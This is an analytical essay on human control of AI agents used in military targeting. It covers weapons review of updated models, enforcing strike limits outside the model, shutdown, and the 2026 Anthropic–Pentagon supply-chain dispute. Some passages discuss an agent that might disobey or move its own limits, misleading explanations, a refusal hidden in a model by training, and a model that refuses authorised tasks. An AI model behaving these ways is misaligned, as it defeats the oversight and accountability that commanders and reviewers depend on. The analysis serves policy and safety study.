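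Suppose the review is complete and the firm then replaces the model to make the agent better at spreadsheets. The brigade's instructions, munitions and box stay the same. The lawyers may have to review the weapon again, depending on how much the update changed. The December draft required a new review if a change had a "significant impact" on the weapon's targeting or effects. In the final week, the United Kingdom proposed "material" instead, because lawyers who review weapons know that term better. The chair used "material" throughout his draft of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript.

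Either word works for a missile, because an engineer knows that a new seeker affects target selection and a new coat of paint does not. An update to a general-purpose model usually changes the whole model, and the update's stated purpose does not show what else has changed. An update meant to improve the model's work with spreadsheets might leave its recognition of launchers unchanged or make it worse, and the firm may not know which, since it probably does not test for launchers. The lawyers would have to repeat the trials to find out whether the change was material, and those trials are most of the work of a new review.

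The sensible rule is to treat each new version as a material change until tests show otherwise. But if the firm releases a version every two months and the trials and review take three, the lawyers will approve each version only after the brigade has stopped using it. The army could avoid this if the old version were kept running, but only the firm can do that in its own data centre, and the international texts do not require it to. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum directs American agencies to prevent material changes that the government has not approved, but the agencies still need the company's agreement.

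Even without notice, the army can detect some updates through the kind of monitoring the Declaration calls for. Technicians could run the same 500 scenes through the agent every morning and stop version B if the answers shifted. This would catch a large change, but not a rare new error that none of the 500 scenes triggers. If the agent then hit a milk tanker, the commander would be accountable under the British approach for a weapon that had changed without her knowledge.

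### Training the people who rely on it

Instructors need less from the firm than the testers or the lawyers do. They can teach staff what the agent does badly by letting them watch it fail in exercises. They would still need a list of known weaknesses in the current version from the firm, and the Declaration's measure on training does not entitle them to one.

A popular general-purpose agent poses an unusual training problem because many officers will have used it before. An officer who has seen it write good reports for a year may trust it to interpret a blurred picture of an orchard. Its explanations will be just as fluent when it is wrong, and the reason it gives for calling a vehicle a launcher may not be how it reached that answer. Staff have to learn to check the picture rather than the explanation, and to check again after an update.

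In version A almost everything depends on this. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. If the agent proposes 40 targets an hour, the officer has 90 seconds for each. In that time she can look at a picture and a map, but she cannot send a drone back to see whether children are picking fruit.

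The army can improve her position without the firm's help. Its program can show her the original pictures next to the agent's summary, and it can limit the number of proposals so that she has ten minutes for each one. It can also record how often she rejects one. If she approves 400 in a row, the agent may be excellent or she may have stopped checking, and her superiors should find out which. Neither the Declaration nor the elements sets a maximum number of proposals or a minimum time for each. The elements do not apply if version A is only a decision-support system.

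### The box, the clock and the count

The elements describe the limits in version B better than any other part of human control. In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty recommended keeping these limits in the text, together with assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. The officer's order already sets the limits, so what matters is where the army puts them.

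An army could type the limits on time, area and number of strikes into the agent's instructions. It would then be relying on the agent to keep track of those limits and obey them, which OpenAI's tests reportedly found GPT-6.1 Astra did not do reliably.

The alternative is to enforce them outside the model. Engineers can program each munition to refuse any target point beyond the box, fit it with a timer, and release only three munitions to the agent so that it cannot make a fourth strike. The agent must also have no access to the settings for the box, or it could move the edge. These measures don't require help from the firm and work equally well after an update.

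One sentence in the adopted text supports the second method. As quoted by OhmyNews, it requires people to exercise judgement in determining the measures needed to comply with IHL, and "to implement such measures in practice", regardless of how they exercise control. An officer who writes a line in the agent's instructions has determined a measure, but if nothing enforces the line, it is hard to say that she has implemented it. Egypt's delegate had objected that putting "control" before "human judgement" would let a state comply by attaching a safety device to a machine. The sentence partly answers this objection, because a timer that nobody had thought about would not meet the requirement for judgement.

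Software outside the model can enforce limits on place, time and number of strikes, but it cannot easily enforce the type of target, because recognising launchers is the agent's job. A second recognition program in the munition would help if its makers had trained it separately. Otherwise, compliance with the rule of distinction depends on the model. The other limits then restrict the damage to three wrong strikes inside 25 square kilometres, which is a real protection, but one of those strikes could still hit the milk tanker.

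Proportionality is harder still. A lorry travelling at 50 km an hour crosses the box in six minutes, so the traffic on a road through it can change completely five times before the mission ends. The officer might reasonably judge at the start that a launcher is worth the risk to a few farm workers, but at minute 25 she may not know that a bus has stopped beside it. The agent may see the bus, and the army will be tempted to let it weigh the passengers against the launcher, but the December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations. A better design would allow the agent to hold back a strike for any reason but never to approve one that the officer's judgement did not cover. If the drone pictures show any civilian vehicle near the launcher, the munition should wait for her decision.

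The July draft also dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC wanted restored. Version B would satisfy the restriction, since a rocket launcher is military by nature. But a minute later the same agent with the same box could accept an order to attack "vehicles carrying soldiers". The restriction would matter a great deal for that order, because it could cover a bus that is a military target only while soldiers are using it.

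### Switching it off

To stop version B, an officer has to stop the munitions as well as close the agent's window, because an order the agent has already sent may still be in force. The army therefore needs a separate link to the munitions or a timer that makes them harmless, which are the mechanisms the December draft asked for. The firm has no part in stopping the munitions. A munition with a 30-minute limit cannot threaten anyone for long, even if it loses every link.

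The firm, by contrast, can switch off the agent at any time. An enemy who jams the network can also cut it off, as can an ordinary fault in a data centre. If the service fails in the twelfth minute with two munitions in the air, they should not continue without further checks towards the last vehicle the agent selected. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the munitions will fly home, crash in an empty field or finish an attack that is already seconds from its target. The Declaration and the December draft both deal with a state's ability to deactivate its own system, but neither covers a supplier who deactivates part of a state's weapon during an attack.

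In version A a failure of the service looks less dangerous, since the guns still work and the officer can plan by hand as long as her staff still know how. But if the brigade has relied on the agent for a year and sent its target analysts elsewhere, it can lose much of its ability to check targets just when it most needs to.

### After a bad strike

Suppose a munition hits the milk tanker. Investigators would want to know what the agent received, what it answered, which version of the model gave the answer, and whether it would give the same answer again. The army can supply the first two if its engineers recorded them. It needs the firm for the others, and the firm may have withdrawn that version by the time the inquiry starts, in which case nobody can rerun it.

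The GGE cut the traceability requirement from the final text. The British delegate explained that traceability in this field usually means the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its "data lineage" and the logic behind its outputs. She did not insist on the word and preferred to refer only to explainability, which the GGE also cut. The loss of traceability is serious for a cloud agent, because its data lineage exists only in the firm's records, and the requirement would have given a ministry a basis for requesting them.

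The December draft also required effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced that paragraph to its essence, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Investigators would therefore depend on their own government's arrangements, which can deteriorate. Military Times reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's system for dealing with civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. At the hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the American military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians. Version A makes this harder to determine, because the record will show that an officer approved the strike, and investigators may look no further.

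Australia's nine stages end with an evaluation that sends lessons back to the designers. In this case a company did most of the design, and it may never receive those lessons. The pictures of the tanker are probably secret, so the army may not be able to show them to the firm, and the firm may not want to retrain a product made for civilian customers on the evidence of one brigade. The army's own engineers might add tankers to the daily tests or keep the munitions from striking near dairy farms, but they cannot correct the mistake in the model itself.

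### The integrated system

A defence ministry can reasonably answer much of this by saying that it controls the integrated system (the agent, the army's program, the munitions, the officers and their orders) and does not need to control the model. Armies have long bought general-purpose parts. A missile may contain commercial chips, and nobody asks how the chip maker trained its engineers. The army tests the missile, limits its use and answers for the result. The September characterisation also applies to the combination as a whole, and the ICRC accepts that people need not always control a weapon directly, as long as they control its effects in an attack.

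Version B shows how much this answer can achieve. If the officer draws the box over empty steppe where scouts have found no civilians, the model's faults hardly matter to anyone but the army, because the worst it can do is waste three munitions. The firm can keep its secrets, the lawyers can review the limits instead of the model, and an overnight update changes little. The state would then have human control in every sense that the life-cycle texts require. It would arguably also have the control that campaigners for meaningful human control want, since the officer has judged everything within the box.

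The answer is weaker when the box contains a village. The army then needs the model to tell launchers from other vehicles, and no limit on area or time can make that distinction. The comparison with the chip also fails here. A chip maker publishes what the chip should do, engineers can list most of the ways it fails, and the chip inside a missile does not change overnight. Nobody has specified how well the agent recognises launchers, and the version that the trials team approved may no longer be in use. Control of the whole is therefore sufficient only if the state can test the agent for the task and then keep the tested version in use. An army that runs its own copy of a model on its own computers can do this, but the brigade in the example cannot, because the firm controls the copy.

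The reply also helps less with version A, though that version seems milder. In version B the agent's output is a command, which software can check against a map and a clock before anything flies. In version A the output is advice, and its effect depends on what an officer believes. The army's program can reject proposals near hospitals on a no-strike list, but it cannot detect that the agent has convincingly described a combine harvester as a launcher or failed to mention the bus. The remaining safeguard is an officer with time and another source of information, and the brigade, not the firm, determines whether she has them.

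## Supplier terms as a form of control: Anthropic and the US defence department in 2026

The firm in the hypothetical case had no opinion about how the brigade used its agent, but in 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the US defence department use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. The dispute was over whether the company that built a general-purpose model or the government that bought it decides what the model may do in war.

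### What the company sold

The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. It also made agreements that year with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to the same amount.

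Anthropic's customers accept a usage policy that lists what they may not do with Claude. The department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

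The work on Claude Gov was divided as follows.

| Stage | Anthropic | The department |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training | Trained the model and shaped what it would refuse | Could send feedback and requests |
| Testing | Ran its own tests | Tested each new model, as did cloud providers, before approving it |
| Permitted uses | Put two bans in the contract | Applied American law and its own rules |
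| Operation | Could not see the requests, or change or shut down the model | Used the model |
| Replacement | Trained each new model | Decided whether to approve it |

This arrangement removed one of the brigade's main problems, which was that its supplier could change the model overnight. A deployed Claude Gov model stayed the same until the department approved a new one, so the department controlled which version its staff used and could test that version for as long as it liked. It had much less influence over training, which determines most of what a model can do. Anthropic would learn about a mistake in the field only if somebody told it.

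### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then ordered in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that every department contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

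On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

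Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The US forces could not stop using Claude at once. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the forces were still using it to support the bombing of Iran. By September, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

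### The company's case

Anthropic's strongest argument was about reliability. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In a January email, he wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess how the department ran operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he added that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist. He said the company had offered to work with the department on making these weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

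A model's developer has seen it fail in training and knows things about it that a buyer would need months to discover. The Political Declaration's measures on documentation, defined uses and testing all depend on someone sharing this kind of knowledge.

But the ban was broader than the argument for it. Version B of the brigade's system needs a reliable model over a village but hardly needs one over empty steppe. A concern about reliability justifies forbidding its use over a village until the model improves, but Anthropic's ban covered both places. An engineer who wanted only to report the model's limits would give error rates and the conditions in which they hold, which the department could compare with its own trials.

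Anthropic also had reasons that better engineering would not remove. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and the company told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". These are legitimate reasons to decline a contract, but they carry less authority than reasons based on Anthropic's knowledge of the model, because the company has no special expertise in what surveillance law should be.

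### The department's case

The department held that the law and the chain of command decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

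If Michael's account is accurate, the worry was reasonable, because a ship's crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile has no time to telephone Anthropic. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond the usage policy itself. In a March statement, Anthropic said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". But a company that grants exemptions from its rule one at a time takes part in particular decisions, even if the rule is general.

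Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor on which the military depends keeps control over lawful uses. His objection fits the state texts well. The guiding principles of 2019 and the British policy both make commanders accountable for attacks, and Anthropic would not be accountable for a ship lost because its software had refused a request.

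The department's position is weak because "lawful" describes how people may use a model, not how well the model works. Whether a commander may lawfully let a model choose targets near a village depends partly on how often it mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher. To apply its own standard, the department therefore needs the knowledge that Anthropic was offering. The department could have accepted Anthropic's warning but rejected its veto, for example by agreeing to run specified trials before anyone connected Claude to a weapon.

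### Two courts, two statutes

On 9 March Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, because the department had acted under two laws. In the California case, the government's account of the danger changed. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

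On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and barred it without giving it a chance to respond. Congress had written the statute for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic was one. The department's own rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had written the assessment while negotiating the contract. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation. The department could still choose another supplier.

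The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Associated Press article *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), two of the three judges held that this law does not require a bad motive. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

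Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin's order makes both incidents look less serious. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other case, an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. The evidence that Claude would fail soldiers was therefore thin, though the majority asked only whether the fear was reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought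 this law also required malicious intent.

The department's remaining fear, that a new model could contain a hidden refusal, is technically sound. Trials that miss a rare fault could also miss a refusal that someone trained the model to show only in rare circumstances. But the same reasoning applies to every supplier of such models, and it supports Anthropic's main point. If the department's own tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a model, they also cannot establish that the model is fit to choose targets alone.

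The department can currently keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but no ban covers the whole federal government. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

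### What other suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The January memorandum also meant that any company signing a new contract would face the same clause. Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department with AI. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" around the model. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its largest government customer, and he apologised for it within a week.

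A technical filter can block a request as it arrives, without anyone having to report a breach, but it can only use what is in the request. In both versions of the brigade's system, the agent receives the same picture and is asked whether the vehicle is a launcher. The request does not show whether an officer will read the answer or a munition will act on it. A contract can allow one use and ban the other, but a supplier that cannot see how the customer uses the model cannot find out whether the customer complies. In either case, the supplier has to trust the buyer about what the model is connected to, which is the fact that matters most.

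Anthropic could have strengthened its ban by training Claude Gov to refuse any task that looked like autonomous targeting. The appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear something close to this. If the ruling stands, American suppliers cannot enforce limits they write into contracts, and they risk exclusion if they build those limits into the model.

Competition weakens any single company's terms further. When the department removed Claude, it also removed Anthropic's bans from its AI work, unless the replacements came with similar ones. An industry-wide rule would be harder to avoid, and it has some support among the people who build these systems. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities. In the California case,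 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could chill professional debate about the technology. That would harm the department too, since engineers who fear for their employer's contracts are less likely to describe a model's faults openly.

### A layer of control or an outside constraint

Supporters of the life-cycle view could count a supplier's refusal as a layer of control. The 2019 guiding principle is loose enough to include it, since an engineer who decides that a model is unfit for a weapon exercises human judgement at an early stage. Anthropic's bans also resembled the limits on use in the sixth of Australia's nine stages, although they came from the people who do the design work in the second stage.

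The texts give this reading only limited support, because in all of them the state directs the early stages. In the Australian and British accounts, officials set the specification and developers meet it. Neither gives a role to a developer who decides what the specification may contain. No government states in these texts that a supplier may refuse, or that a state should listen when it does.

The refusal is therefore better understood as an outside constraint, like a chemical company's refusal to sell an ingredient. It can keep one product out of one kind of weapon. Under the state texts, a layer of control should also connect to the layers around it, so that what engineers learn reaches testers and what testers learn reaches the commander. Anthropic's bans did not pass on this kind of knowledge. An officer who read them would learn that she must not use Claude in an autonomous weapon,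 but not how often it mistakes a tractor for a launcher.

A state could make such a term part of its own control and still keep the final decision. For example, a ministry could require its legal reviewers to respond when a supplier says a model is unfit for some use. The reviewers could overrule the supplier, but only after testing the model in the conditions at issue and recording why the results satisfied them. A commander could then rely on a tested judgement, and the company would have no say in any operation. The Declaration's measure on testing and the Australian and British rules on accepting risk are compatible with this.

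The texts do not account for a supplier with its own continuing interest in how the customer behaves. Gun makers have generally not asked navies to promise anything about targets. A company that sells one model to armies, schools and insurers has a public reputation to protect and employees who object to some uses, and it knows that a failure in a weapon would affect all its other business. The GGE considered how to protect such companies from the rules, but did not consider that a company might want stricter limits than a state.

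### What civilian law asks of the firm

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed civilian law on general-purpose models, and its duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A company that puts such a model on the European market must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

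The Act does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. If a European brigade builds version B around a commercial model, the targeting system is therefore outside the Act, but the model itself probably is not, because its supplier also sells it to insurers. A model trained and sold only for defence is a harder case, because the exclusion refers to systems and the duties at issue apply to models.

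This gives the brigade's engineers some unintended help. The company must describe the model's abilities and limits in a document for businesses that build civilian products. The army probably cannot demand that document under the Act, but the company can hardly claim that it doesn't exist. The document must include any acceptable use policy, which means that European lawmakers treated suppliers' terms as a normal part of selling a model. They did not require companies to forbid autonomous weapons, or ministries to respect such a ban.

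The civilian evaluations would seldom test what the army needs to know. A company looking for systemic risk tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human oversight, but has no reason to test whether the model can tell a launcher from a combine harvester in ploughed fields. The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. If version B hit the milk tanker, the army would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone, and a company that could not see its customer's requests, as Anthropic could not, would have nothing to report.
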